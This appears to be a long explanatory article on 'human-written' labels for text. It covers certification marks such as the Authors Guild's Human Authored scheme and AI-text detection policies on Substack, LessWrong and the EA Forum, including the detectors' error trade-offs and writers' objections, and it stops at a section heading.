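# Human-written labels and platform filters for AI-written text

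## What a "human-written" label claims

A "human-written" label is a notice on a book, article or post that a person, not an AI system, wrote the text. Some authors put such notices on their own work, and some organisations license them as certification marks. Some websites label posts that look machine-made as AI-written, or hide them. These practices are a response to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce fluent prose from a short prompt.

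A language model writes a text one small piece at a time, where a piece is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats. Developers train the model to do this by running it over an enormous quantity of human writing and adjusting it until it predicts the next piece well. They then adjust it further towards answers that human raters prefer. The model chooses the words, while the person who types the prompt decides the subject and perhaps the tone.

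Language models pick up habits of wording in training. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues compared recent webpages with pages from 2023. They found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent, and words such as "delve" and "testament" more than twice as frequent. People use em dashes too, so a single dash doesn't prove that a model wrote the text. But many small habits add up over a few hundred words, and AI detectors rely on them. A detector is software that estimates, from the finished text alone, how likely it is that a model wrote it or how much of it a model wrote.

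### How much online text comes from models

Pew Research Center also tested 10,000 English pages from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It used Open Pangram, a freely available detector that scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and one page in ten scored 0.2 or more. Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, however, and among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so the 35% may not hold for new pages in general. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a different archive and a different version of the detector, and also put the share among newly published websites at roughly 35% by mid-2025.

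Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found a much higher number for the web as a whole. They ran the detector Open Pangram on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and a second detector, Binoculars, on the English ones. Pages from before 2022 contain next to no AI-written text, so nearly every flag on them must be an error, and the team used those errors to correct the later counts. Their estimate for August 2026 is 24% of pages in all languages and 33% of pages in English.

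The two counts for English pages, Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33%, differ widely even though they are only a month apart and use the same archive and main detector. Correcting for missed AI pages explains little of the gap. If Open Pangram misses three in ten, roughly the rate Visokay and colleagues measured on one English benchmark, the correction would raise Pew's figure only to about 14%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how each team set the detector and which text they gave it. Visokay and colleagues used a setting that flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew, and they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Both counts also include pages that a person wrote and a model then edited, so neither estimates the amount of purely machine-made text.

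The figure changes again if one counts only new articles. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports that the firm Graphite found about half of new English-language articles were written mainly by models, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite used the detectors Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. Web archives mostly miss social networks, where many labels and filters operate. For LinkedIn, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 estimate that more than 40% of long posts are AI-generated.

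### Account, wording, responsibility

A notice that a human is behind a text can mean that a person controls the account that posted it, that a person chose the words, or that a person answers for the content and will correct it or take the blame if it is wrong.

The sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into an animator, who utters the words, an author, who composes them, and a principal, whose position they establish. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) uses these terms to explain why readers of an ordinary email seldom had to separate the three roles. A press secretary utters words that speechwriters composed on behalf of an office, and the audience can see this arrangement from the podium and its presidential seal. An email has no such marker, and its reader assumes that the sender is also the author. A language model can now compose the email for the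 sender without leaving any visible sign.

Any of the three claims can hold while the other two fail. Control of the account is the easiest to separate from the others. Reddit, the discussion site, has said it will ask some accounts to prove that a human runs them. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has no plans for now to act against people who post AI-written text, and wants only "a real, live human" behind each account. Reddit does not want to identify that human, and MediaPost quotes Huffman as saying that the site means to preserve its users' anonymity. Someone who passes the check can therefore post a model's answer to a question they do not understand, under a pseudonym, and abandon the account if the answer proves wrong.

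Goffman's speechwriter only chooses the words. The press secretary speaks them, and the office takes the consequences.

The remaining case comes from academic publishing. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, lets authors publish model-generated passages if they fully disclose them, and it holds those authors accountable for the published work, according to a survey of such rules in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026). A researcher who publishes such a passage did not choose its words and does not run the site where the ACM publishes it, but has to answer for any error in it.

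Taking responsibility for a text may also deserve less credit than writing it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) relays an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use an AI co-author expose themselves to blame if things go wrong but don't deserve equal praise if they go well. If that is right, "I stand behind this" is a weaker claim than "I wrote this", and a writer who substitutes the first for the second is being slightly unfair to the reader.

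Taken literally, a "human-written" label claims only that a person wrote the words. Readers may well also assume that the account is that person's own and that the person takes responsibility for it, since until recently the three usually came together.

### From spell-checking to full generation

A program can contribute to the wording of a text to different degrees. It may correct the spelling, finish a sentence, smooth out a clumsy paragraph, translate the whole piece, rewrite it for style, or draft it from the writer's notes. At the far end, it produces an article from a one-line prompt. Text is AI-assisted if a person and a model both shaped the wording, and AI-written if the wording comes mainly from the model, whoever posts it.

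Researchers draw the line at different points in this range. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, estimate that 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consist mostly of machine-generated prose. They wanted to exclude sites where a person wrote the pages and a model polished them. To check this, they built 328 such sites, and their method wrongly flagged between one and three of them in each trial. Pew's count includes substantial editing by AI. Certification schemes and platforms use still other cutoffs.

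Xexéo doubts that one scale can work, since a model may have edited every sentence of a text whose ideas are the writer's own, or supplied the ideas without writing any of the sentences. Developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, had the same difficulty when they discussed an AI policy in July 2026. One of them, Moritz Angermann, proposed seven terms. "Human-written" meant that a person had composed every substantive character, "machine-written" meant that a machine had, and several kinds of delegation, guidance and editing lay between. Angermann also defined "human-authored" as work over which a person exercises judgement and for which they take responsibility, however its parts came about. The term sounds like a claim about wording, although its definition concerns responsibility. Another participant, Tom, objected along these lines, replying that all the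 terms except "human-written" seemed to admit large sections of model output. Tom preferred an earlier proposal that let contributors take ideas and structure from a model but asked them to write every word themselves.

Definitions like these can be hard to apply in practice, for example when a writer dictates a draft and has a model tidy it. If the model only removes the "ums" and false starts and adds punctuation, the words are still the writer's, as they would be if a secretary had typed them up, and "human-written" seems fair. But many tidying tools also replace phrases, merge sentences or reorder points. The text is then AI-assisted, and the writer may not have noticed the change. Comparing the recording with the result would show whether the tool had done this, but few people keep the recording.

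Translation is a less intuitive case. Someone drafts an article in Portuguese and asks a model to translate it into English. The argument, the examples and the order of points are the writer's, but the model chose nearly all the English words. If the label depends on who chose the words, the Portuguese text is human-written and the English text is AI-written, which will strike many such writers as unjust. Dolezal and colleagues list help for non-native speakers among the good uses of AI text online. A short notice ("written in Portuguese, translated by a model") would be accurate and easy to add, but a badge with only two settings cannot convey this.

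A student might ask a model for an argument, understand it, close the window and write it out in their own words. The result is literally "human-written", and the proposal that Tom preferred would allow the label. A researcher who did the same would have to declare the AI use under a policy that Brazil's national research council, the CNPq, issued in March 2026, because it covers AI use at any phase of the research. Tom's preferred rule serves readers who want a person's sentences, but readers who care whose thinking they are reading need a disclosure like the CNPq's, because they can't tell from the label alone that the argument came from a model.

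The last case is the simplest to judge. If a person asks a model for an essay and retypes it word for word, the essay is still AI-written, because the person chose none of the words. The only difficulty is finding out that this happened.

### Four kinds of evidence, two kinds of error

A label can be based on four kinds of evidence: the finished text, the author's own word, a record of the writing, and proof that a person is behind the account. The retyped essay shows how they differ. A detector examines only the finished text, so retyping doesn't change its score. A declaration depends on the typist's honesty, and this typist is dishonest. A process record, meaning a log of keystrokes, pastes and revisions, would show a person typing, though perhaps with suspiciously few revisions. A person check would correctly confirm that a human being is behind the account, but it doesn't test who wrote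 the text.

In practice people combine several kinds of evidence. According to the Reuters Institute at Oxford, the certification company ProudlyHuman has applicants verify an email address and phone number and declare that they used no more than minimal generative AI, then runs their text through several detectors. Editors who doubt a reporter can ask to see the document's history. None of this evidence directly shows that anyone takes responsibility for the text, although a declaration under a real name gives readers someone to hold to it.

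A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is human-written text flagged as AI-written, and a false negative is AI-written text passed as human. Other evidence can mislead in the same two ways. A lying author who gets a badge is equivalent to a false negative, and an honest author who cannot produce a draft history may be wrongly refused one, which is like a false positive. The two errors also trade off against each other. He and Govindan report that, on one standard benchmark, adjusting the detector Binoculars to wrongly flag 1% of human texts instead of 5% raised the share of AI text it missed from 20% to 27%.

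Often nobody can tell whether an error has occurred, or which kind. In October 2026, days after a short story won the Caine Prize for African Writing, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The organisers put the story under review. The author denies using AI, and there was still no ruling when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. ProudlyHuman allows for this uncertainty by telling applicants whose texts fail that it "could not confirm" human authorship, which leaves open the possibility that the test was wrong. Readers can also infer very little from a missing "human-written" badge, since most writers have never applied for one.

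The harm done by misjudging a text's origin depends on whether the judgment is used to label the text or to filter it. A label is a notice about the text's origin, and readers can still read the post and disagree with the label. A filter is a rule or a reader's setting that hides, demotes or rejects posts by their estimated origin. For example, Reddit's "[App]" tag, which marks accounts that software runs for a registered developer, is a label, while a setting that removed all such accounts from a reader's feed would be a filter. A writer can see a wrong label and complain about it, but if a filter wrongly hides a post, readers never see it and the writer may notice only that fewer people reply. A label can also include a phrase such as "translated by a model", whereas a filter that hides posts requires someone to choose a cut-off for how much AI use is allowed.

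## Certification marks for human authors

A certification mark is a badge that its owner licenses to others for goods that meet a published standard. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers with more than 15,000 members, introduced the Human Authored mark in January 2025 for members only. In March 2026 it opened the mark to all authors whose books are published in the United States. Writers' organisations in Britain and Canada have also joined the scheme.

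### How an author gets the Human Authored mark

The author first opens an account and proves who they are. Guild members did this when they joined, and everyone else goes through Veriff, an online identity-checking company. The author then enters the details of one book and signs a licence agreement for it, which includes a promise that a human wrote the text. Non-members pay $10 per title. The author gets a badge with a registration number to print on the cover or copyright page, and the Guild lists the title in a searchable public database. If a book has several authors, all of them must sign before any of them gets the badge.

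The Authors Guild announced in March 2026 that an author can register up to ten titles a year, or more with special permission. This limit is enough for most novelists but restricts people who generate books by the hundred.

The Authors Guild does not examine the text of the books it certifies. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material, though it may adopt one if that changes. The only evidence that a book is human-authored is therefore a promise, and the identity check confirms who made it.

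The text must be "fully authored by one or more human beings and not generated by AI", apart from a *de minimis* (trifling) amount. The Guild took this threshold from the US Copyright Office, which requires authors to exclude any larger amount of AI-generated text from a copyright application. A spelling or grammar checker that changes single words is acceptable, but a tool that rewrites full sentences makes the book ineligible. This ban can conflict with the *de minimis* allowance, since twenty rewritten sentences are a trifling share of a long novel but would still seem to make it ineligible.

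The rules on using AI before the writing starts are less clear. In its March 2026 announcement, the Guild said that research, brainstorming and outlining with AI do not disqualify a book. The FAQ is stricter, allowing outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level". It also says that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the "spirit" of the scheme, but concedes that the definition covers only the text. A novelist who takes a plot from a chatbot and then writes every sentence seems to meet the definition but violate the spirit, and it is hard to tell whether that breaks the licence. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called even the allowance for outlining a disappointing concession to publishing executives.

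The badge covers the text of one work. The paperback and the ebook share a registration, but a translation needs its own. An author who writes a novel in Portuguese and has a model translate it could certify the original but not the English version. The English edition could apparently mention the badge, as long as it made clear that the badge referred to the Portuguese text. A model can produce the title, index and table of contents, but not the cover art, even though the badge doesn't cover the art.

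### When a claim is false

The Guild relies on its own monitoring and on reports from readers and other authors to find misuse. Anyone who uses the badge without a licence infringes a trademark. An author who signs the licence for a machine-written book also breaks a contract, and may be committing consumer fraud. *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, a post on the watchdog blog Writer Beware from when the scheme launched, quotes the licence's clause on books that don't meet the standard. The author must stop using the mark at once and, if the Guild asks, notify every distributor and customer who may have received the book. For a professional writer, sending that notice would probably be more damaging than losing the badge.

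The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, set out the next steps in a reply to the publishing commentator Jane Friedman, who published it on her site in March 2026. Staff can send cease-and-desist letters and work with Amazon to take down books that use the mark fraudulently. In some cases, she wrote, the Guild will have to sue. A lawsuit costs at least six figures, and the Guild has no litigation fund beyond what it can save from the fees.

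Those fees bring in little money. According to Rasenberger, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026. Even if every title had brought in $10, the total would be $50,000, half of what she estimates the cheapest lawsuit would cost, and members pay nothing. The Guild could presumably afford to sue over a flagrant case or two, but not routinely.

Proof is a bigger problem than money. The FAQ has no procedure for disputed reports, and it doesn't explain what evidence would persuade the Guild or how an accused author could respond. Since the Guild distrusts detectors, a high detector score alone should not be enough. Better evidence might be a chatbot's reply accidentally left in the printed text, testimony from an editor who saw the prompts, or chat logs that a court ordered the author to hand over. An author who had a model draft a chapter and then edited it carefully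 would leave no such evidence in the book.

Until March 2026 only Guild members could register, and about one in five had done so, a respectable share for a voluntary scheme in its first year. But the total of 5,000 titles doesn't show how many new books carry the mark, because the Guild accepts books of any age. An author can certify a novel from 1995, when no model could have written it.

### Where other schemes draw the line

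The British Society of Authors runs the Human Authored scheme for books published in the United Kingdom. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November 2026 with its *Human Authored Program*, which is open only to members. Authors make a legal declaration that the text is their own intellectual creation, the result of their "skill, labour, and judgment". The definition makes no exception for small amounts of generated text. It accepts AI tools used "for assistive purposes only", such as grammar checks, research and outlining, but rejects text produced by prompting a model. It refers to a "sole author", so it is unclear whether co-written books qualify. The union accepts only books published since 2020, because machine writing was so rare before then that a badge would add nothing.

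*18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein* (Hesse, 2026) describes a label that 18 German-language children's publishers, including Ravensburger and dtv, presented at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October. Its wording translates as "By people: written, designed, checked". The publishers commit to texts by human authors, illustrations by artists, and an in-house editorial check, but they may still use AI for research and internal processes. Apparently nobody outside the publishing houses will check whether they keep to these commitments. Another children's publisher, Loewe, had already introduced its own "Without AI" label in February, according to *Made by humans* (Pape, 2026).

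Some schemes use a percentage. The Not By AI badge, which people award to their own websites and artworks, asks for 90% human work by the creator's own estimate. Verify My Writing, a paid service, gives a seal to texts that score at least 95 out of 100 on the detector Pangram. Authortegrity, a project of a book-design company, set its threshold at 50%. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a detector score of 95 combines how likely it is that a person wrote the text with how much of it they wrote, while Authortegrity's 50% was meant to be the share of the book that a human originally created. An author who wrote most of a book unaided and then had a model polish every page could get very different results from the two schemes.

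Authortegrity planned to give the detector only a minor part in the final score. It would also have used identity checks, the author's publishing history (with books from before 2022 counting in the author's favour), early drafts and people to vouch for the writer. This was meant to make applying more trouble than it was worth for somebody mass-producing generated books, but easy enough for a real author. The app opened for sign-ups in October 2024, but by January 2026 it was "on hold until further notice".

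The Authenticity Initiative charged authors $50 a year, asked them for a pledge, and checked that they had a genuine social media presence and real listings on book sites. It could permanently ban a pen name if the author had knowingly lied. A ban costs less than a lawsuit, but an author can quickly adopt a new pen name.

### Checking news before publication

Newspapers have a different problem because their editors often have to judge text from strangers. Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalism, launched a system called Made by Humans in September 2026 after finding more than 1,000 articles that cited fake or AI-generated experts. It had also exposed a supposed freelance journalist, Margaux Blanchard, who used AI to pitch made-up feature articles that several publications printed.

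The system is built into the software that editors use to publish. Pangram checks the text, and a second company's detector checks images, video and audio. AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026) lists three possible ratings: AI Generated, AI Assisted and Human Made. An editor who sees a warning must review the material before overriding the warning and publishing. The system logs each check, and articles that pass can carry a badge linked to a certificate. Publishers who disclose that AI helped with an article can show a different badge.

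In November Press Gazette announced that it was believed to be the first news outlet independently verified as human-made. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*, an article that a model drafted and a human edited, points out that the announcement described no separate outside audit and gave no accuracy figures for the system. Press Gazette also owns half of the joint venture that runs it, with the payments company Flip-Pay owning the rest. The detectors are independent of the newsroom, then, but the certifier isn't, and the editor who can override a warning works for the publication that gets the badge. (Pangram claims one false positive in 10,000 texts, a figure that leaves open how much AI-written text it misses.)

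An article can truthfully earn a "Human Made" rating and still mislead its readers, for example if a public-relations firm invents an expert and someone there writes the quotations without AI. If a model wrote the quotations, Made by Humans would catch them, because it can rate single sentences.

The main schemes compare as follows.

| Mark | Who certifies | Check before the mark appears | Where the line lies | Sanction |
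|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | Authors Guild | Author's identity, not the text | Trifling AI text only; no rewriting of full sentences | Loss of the mark, notice to distributors, possible damages |
| Human Authored (Canada) | Writers' Union of Canada | Membership and a legal declaration | No generated text; assistive tools allowed | Liability for breaking a signed agreement |
| "By people" | 18 German-language children's publishers | The publisher's own editing | People write the text and make the pictures | Apparently no outside enforcement |
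| Verify My Writing | A private company | Pangram score | 95 out of 100 | No seal below the line |
| Made by Humans | Press Gazette and Flip-Pay | Detectors, then an editor | "Human Made" rating, with a separate badge for AI-assisted work | Warning that an editor can override |

### The objection that a promise is not a check

Friedman started the exchange with the Guild by arguing that certification without independent verification is "not meaningful". She asked how anyone can certify that an author didn't use AI if nobody can know for certain. Writer Beware goes further and calls such marks deceptive, because most readers will never see the licence terms and will assume that somebody tested the book, when the only assurance is a "pinkie swear".

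The Guild replies that much of commerce relies on signed promises. Authors already promise their publishers that a book is their own original work. Publishers don't verify this before signing, and rely on the author's liability if it proves untrue. Rasenberger added that the mark is voluntary, so an author who uses a model can easily avoid trouble by not applying. She doubted that many would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars in liability to use it.

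A verified name answers part of the objection well because it gives readers someone to hold to the promise. The identity check and the ten-title limit also make the scheme unattractive to people who mass-produce books under invented names.

Friedman was more worried about established authors who aren't entirely honest about their AI use, or who believe that their particular use doesn't count. After talking to small presses that run Pangram on their contracted authors' manuscripts, she guessed that between a quarter and a half of works, particularly nonfiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. By her own account this is a hunch from a few conversations, and AI assistance includes uses that the Guild allows. Still, if the promises these authors made in their publishing contracts haven't kept generated text out of manuscripts, it isn't obvious why a second promise to the Guild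 would.

The comparison with publishing contracts is also imperfect, because AI use is much harder to catch than plagiarism. A publisher who suspects plagiarism can look for the copied book and compare the two, but a sentence from a language model usually has no original to compare it with. The promise is just as binding, but the threat of damages deters people only as far as they expect to be caught.

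Some authors may break the promise without knowing it. A commenter on Friedman's article described a manuscript that had been in progress for years. Its author might not know whether the first editor used AI, or remember whether a chatbot helped with a paragraph of the third draft in a conversation since deleted. Rasenberger ties liability to what the author knows, which protects honest authors who forget, but readers still see an inaccurate badge.

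It is also unclear whether readers are looking for the badge. Friedman knew of no study showing that certified books sell better, and thought that publishers weren't eager to certify. In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 87% thought that a "human-made" guarantee would increase readers' trust (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). But they were predicting how readers would react, and people in their trade would like such a guarantee to succeed. Friedman's copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction, told her that she would value a reliable signal. Friedman would rather let writers choose their tools and "judge based on output, not process". A memoirist who had disclosed her own AI use quoted that remark with approval in Fortune (2026).

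Other critics think AI-written books should carry the label instead. The Guild agrees and has campaigned since 2023 for a law that would require this. Rasenberger complained that Amazon makes publishers disclose AI use but does not share the answers. The Society of Authors described its own stamp as a "sticking plaster" until AI-written books carry labels, according to a Guardian editorial that Currier (2026) quotes.

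### Organic food and Fair Trade

Certifiers often compare their marks with food labels. In an April 2026 press release, Proudly Human, which runs applicants' texts through several detectors, called its standard "similar in spirit to organic or fair-trade certification". *Certified organic and AI-free* reported that Books By People, a British start-up, offers independent publishers an "Organic Literature" stamp. Rasenberger mentioned gluten-free labels and Energy Star, the American mark for efficient appliances.

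Like an organic label, a human-authorship label describes how something was made, which the buyer can't see in the product. But organic certifiers inspect farms, usually once a year. They check the farmer's purchase and sales records, compare the harvest with the size of the fields, and sometimes test for pesticide residues. Fairtrade auditors also visit producers. Gluten and electricity are easier still to check, since a laboratory can measure both in the finished product. By its own account, the Guild has no reliable way to test a finished book, and it doesn't inspect the writing process either.

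An author is also harder to inspect than a farmer. An inspector can visit a farm while it is operating, but a writer works alone and has usually finished writing by the time they apply. The closest equivalent to a farm visit would be to review the writer's drafts, as Authortegrity planned to do in doubtful cases.

Some certifiers try to make up for this by combining weaker checks. BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* describes a scheme with an identity check, a pledge, several detectors and a legally binding declaration. The scheme also audits works after certification, because an author can revise an ebook once it has the badge, and lets authors appeal if the detectors wrongly flag them. The $10 fee for a first book can pay for software, but hardly for a person to read the manuscript, let alone its drafts.

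## Labels, scans and filters on platforms

Certifiers review a book when its author applies, but a website that receives thousands of posts a day can't rely on applications because few of the people who post would submit one. It has to check the text with software or trust its users to say how they wrote it. During 2026, three sites that publish a lot of long writing combined these methods in different ways, and their users argued publicly about the results. All three use the same detector, Pangram, so they differ mainly in who starts the check and how a high score affects a post.

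### Substack: a scan that readers request

Substack hosts newsletters, many of them paid, and short posts called notes. On 21 July 2026 its chief executive, Chris Best, announced a button that runs Pangram on a post, note, reply or comment and estimates how much of the text a person wrote. Best used the word "Claudefishing", after Anthropic's chatbot Claude, for the problem of readers giving time and attention to writing that seems human but has no human thought behind it.

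According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans*, the button works only on texts of more than 100 words published after the announcement. Substack sets no threshold, so readers get a percentage and decide what to make of it. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* reports that only the reader who runs the scan sees the result. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, a company spokesperson says the scans don't affect which posts the site shows to people. A newsletter that Pangram attributes entirely to a model therefore circulates as widely as before, unless readers who scan it lose interest.

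Authors can run Pangram on a draft, report and remove a scan they think is wrong, or disable scanning on a post before or after publishing it. If they disable it, readers see "AI detection unavailable", according to the newsletter post *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* Authors can also add a "How I make this" statement describing their process and any use of AI. The platform does not compare this statement with the scan, and authors can remove scores they dislike, so the check works mainly on authors who choose to leave it on.

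An author may have reasons for switching the scan off other than hiding AI use, though some readers will presumably take "unavailable" as an admission. In *Why I won’t be using Pangram AI scoring*, Smiley objects that every scan sends the text to Pangram, even if the author has opted out of collection by AI companies' bots. Smiley suspects that Pangram will train on the text, and points out that an author who reports an error gives it more data.

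Other writers were angrier. Mack Collier, who publishes a small newsletter, refused to apologise for using AI and said that without it the posts would be fewer and less well organised. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, worried that a single false accusation can do almost irreversible damage to the reputation of a writer who doesn't use AI at all. The phrase "witch hunt" comes from Sam Illingworth, a professor with a newsletter about AI. Illingworth (2026), in *Substack's AI Detector and the Return of the Witch Hunt*, shares Best's worry about feeds full of text that nobody meant, but uses the post itself and a free "humanising" tool, which rewords text to get past detectors, to argue that the scan is worth very little. Illingworth told 404 Media that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers and neurodiverse writers, and that using them treats writers with suspicion when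 a site should be building trust. But Illingworth thought the "How I make this" statement was the right sort of conversation to encourage.

Substack replied that it wants to give readers context and doesn't mean to penalise AI-assisted writing. Best had already written that authors should be free to choose their tools. The company also concedes that a scan can show whether AI shaped the words, but not whether somebody took care over the piece. This answers the complaint about Substack's own conduct, but not about what readers do with a score. A reader can post a screenshot of a scan to thousands of others, and the author can remove the scan from Substack but not the screenshot. Tech Trenches, a technology newsletter, complained that the result attaches to the writer even though Substack had spent three years telling writers to post notes often.

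Some critics thought the button was too weak to make a difference. The developer Perry Metzger argued that anyone can use a detector to train a model that evades it, and the researcher Mor Naaman expected writers to scan their own work and find ways to avoid being flagged. Substack makes this easy by letting writers scan drafts. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that in January, six months before Substack's launch, people were already rerunning their prompts until Pangram returned 0%.

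### LessWrong: marked blocks, with a detector behind them

LessWrong is a discussion site for long essays on reasoning and AI. Its old rule required authors who used a model to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include nothing they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the last condition amounted to a ban. The moderators admit that they enforced it fairly consistently against new members and very inconsistently against established ones.

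In March 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put "LLM output" (LLM stands for large language model) into special blocks, each with a header that names the model. The category covers anything a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and anything a person wrote that a model substantially revised. It excludes text that a model only lightly edited, as well as facts and arguments that an author worked out with a model's help, provided the author writes the sentences. Text that "borrows language" from a model counts as LLM output, but a moderator later explained that this meant whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write, and that authors could freely use single terms.

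Writers are supposed to mark AI text themselves, but the site also scans the unmarked text of each post and automatically rejects the post if that text scores above a certain level. Before March this applied only to new members. The moderators extended it to everyone and said they would also lower the level, but they didn't publish the number. They also didn't define "substantially"; their only explanation, in a footnote, is "We'll know it when we see it." Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, was more specific in the comments. He wrote that a model may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but once it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs, the text belongs in a block.

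Putting text in a marked block doesn't guarantee publication. Moderators review every new member's first post, and they warn that one consisting largely of marked text will probably be rejected. For suspected model text, LessWrong sends a rejection notice under the heading "Not obviously not Language Model". This standard puts the burden on the newcomer, because moderators only need to be unsure that a person wrote the text. An author who disagrees can message them. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* also describes a public log where anyone can read the rejected submissions, usually with a reason, and look for good ones that the moderators misjudged, which few filters allow.

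The sharpest objections came from writers who dictate. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, speaks a full rough draft, gives the recording to Google's model Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and then edits the result. Under the rules as written, several of Nanda's most widely read posts seemed to belong entirely in blocks, which Nanda expected readers to take as a sign of slop (mass-produced text that isn't worth reading). Habryka replied that transcription was a different case that the moderators hadn't considered, and that light editing afterwards was fine. A moderator added that all four posts Nanda had linked scored 0.0 on the site's detector. This settled Nanda's case, but it also suggested that in practice the rule depends on detector scores and on whether a text sounds like a model to the moderators, which isn't what the written policy says.

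Nanda then proposed a different test, in which authors could avoid the block by vouching for every sentence as if they had written it. A moderator accepted this as roughly the real standard but didn't trust authors to apply it, because even respected members had misjudged their own posts. As a compromise, authors can ask the moderators to review a heavily edited post before publication and exempt it. Another member's experience supports the moderator's doubt. Two-thirds of the way through a long series that Claude had tidied from dictation, this member at first saw no difference from their normal writing. They later reread the transcripts, found them "basically useless" to anybody else, and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. They blamed the dictation more than Claude, so the episode shows how easily authors can misjudge a text they know too well, not that Claude distorts meaning.

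One commenter objected that good writing done together with a model almost never has separate human and AI parts to put in separate blocks. The moderators agreed that the feature doesn't fit such work neatly. They let authors label a block "LLM+Human" and are considering finer categories, but each new category gives authors and readers more to learn. They rejected Nanda's idea of a tag showing how much of a post came from AI, because they want posts to be an author's own testimony, and readers wouldn't know which parts of a partly AI-written post to believe.

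Readers also had trouble seeing the blocks, which at first differed from ordinary text mainly in using a sans-serif font. The announcement contained a long block written by Claude, and one reader nearly posted a complaint that the announcement violated the new policy. Others thought Claude had written only the first paragraph. People who follow the site through a feed reader may not see the font at all. Habryka deliberately kept the design discreet, thinking that readers who wonder about a passage should be able to find out whether AI wrote it, but that an obtrusive box would discourage authors from using the blocks.

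### The EA Forum: from declarations to automatic labels

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. On 7 May, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) set out the site's first rules on LLM use. Authors had to declare at the top of a post if a model had written any part of it, but not if they had only used one for research, feedback or grammar corrections.

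The moderators gave up on this after eight weeks. Authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, were adding unnecessary declarations. Others posted low-effort text with a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide who should have declared, and they found it "remarkably accurate". They don't report how often either problem occurred or how often Pangram was right or wrong. They could rarely check independently who wrote a post, so they were comparing Pangram with their own judgment.

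Under the version of its policy adopted on 3 July, the EA Forum (2026) uses Pangram to scan every post and assign it to one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose bands over exact percentages so that small errors by Pangram would matter less. They haven't published the boundaries, but set them so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. A post near a boundary can still land in the wrong band, and the difference between "Partly" and "Mostly" may matter a good deal to its author. Authors can see the label in advance by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds, and can dispute it by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post. The software doesn't label comments or "quick takes", the Forum's short posts, but the moderators ask authors to declare any that a model wrote.

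A label doesn't affect where a post appears, but moderators separately take low-quality and off-topic posts off the front page and leave them on the author's personal blog. They say that text written entirely by a model nearly always counts as low quality. They still rejected a ban, because some writers get their ideas across better with a model and some readers don't mind.

Several objections to the May version concerned its effect on a post's opening. One reader wanted declarations moved further down, since the first line should hold the reader, and observed that the standard warning was frightening people into declaring every trivial use. Another thought a compulsory note at the top implied the author had done something slightly wrong, and that people might choose worse ways of working to avoid adding one. Toby Tremlett, who co-wrote the policy, admitted it was meant to make drafting with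 AI slightly more burdensome, but expected that it would seldom make anyone's post worse. The July labels solve the problem of needless declarations, but they don't remove the stigma, and authors can no longer choose the wording.

The users also disagreed about whether the wording of a post matters. Nick Laing, a frequent contributor, wanted to know whose words they were reading and said they valued the meeting of minds on the Forum as much as the quality of the arguments. An opponent replied that one person can copy a model's bad reasoning in their own words, while another can check every claim and revise the phrasing with a model many times. The scan would label only the second post. Someone else compared writing with a model to ghostwriting, which senior researchers use without much complaint, but Laing thought undisclosed ghostwriting was wrong too.

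The three policies compare as follows.

| | Substack | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the check | A reader, one text at a time | The author marks text, then software checks the rest | Software, on every post |
| Where the line lies | The reader decides | Text that a model wrote or substantially edited | Four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI |
| Threshold | None | An unpublished detector score | Unpublished boundaries that let small amounts through |
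| Appeal | Author reports and removes the scan, or disables scanning | Message to the moderators | Message to the moderators, or a report on one's own post |
| Consequence | One reader sees an estimate | Automatic rejection of unmarked text | Public label on the post |

### Rejecting, demoting and hiding posts

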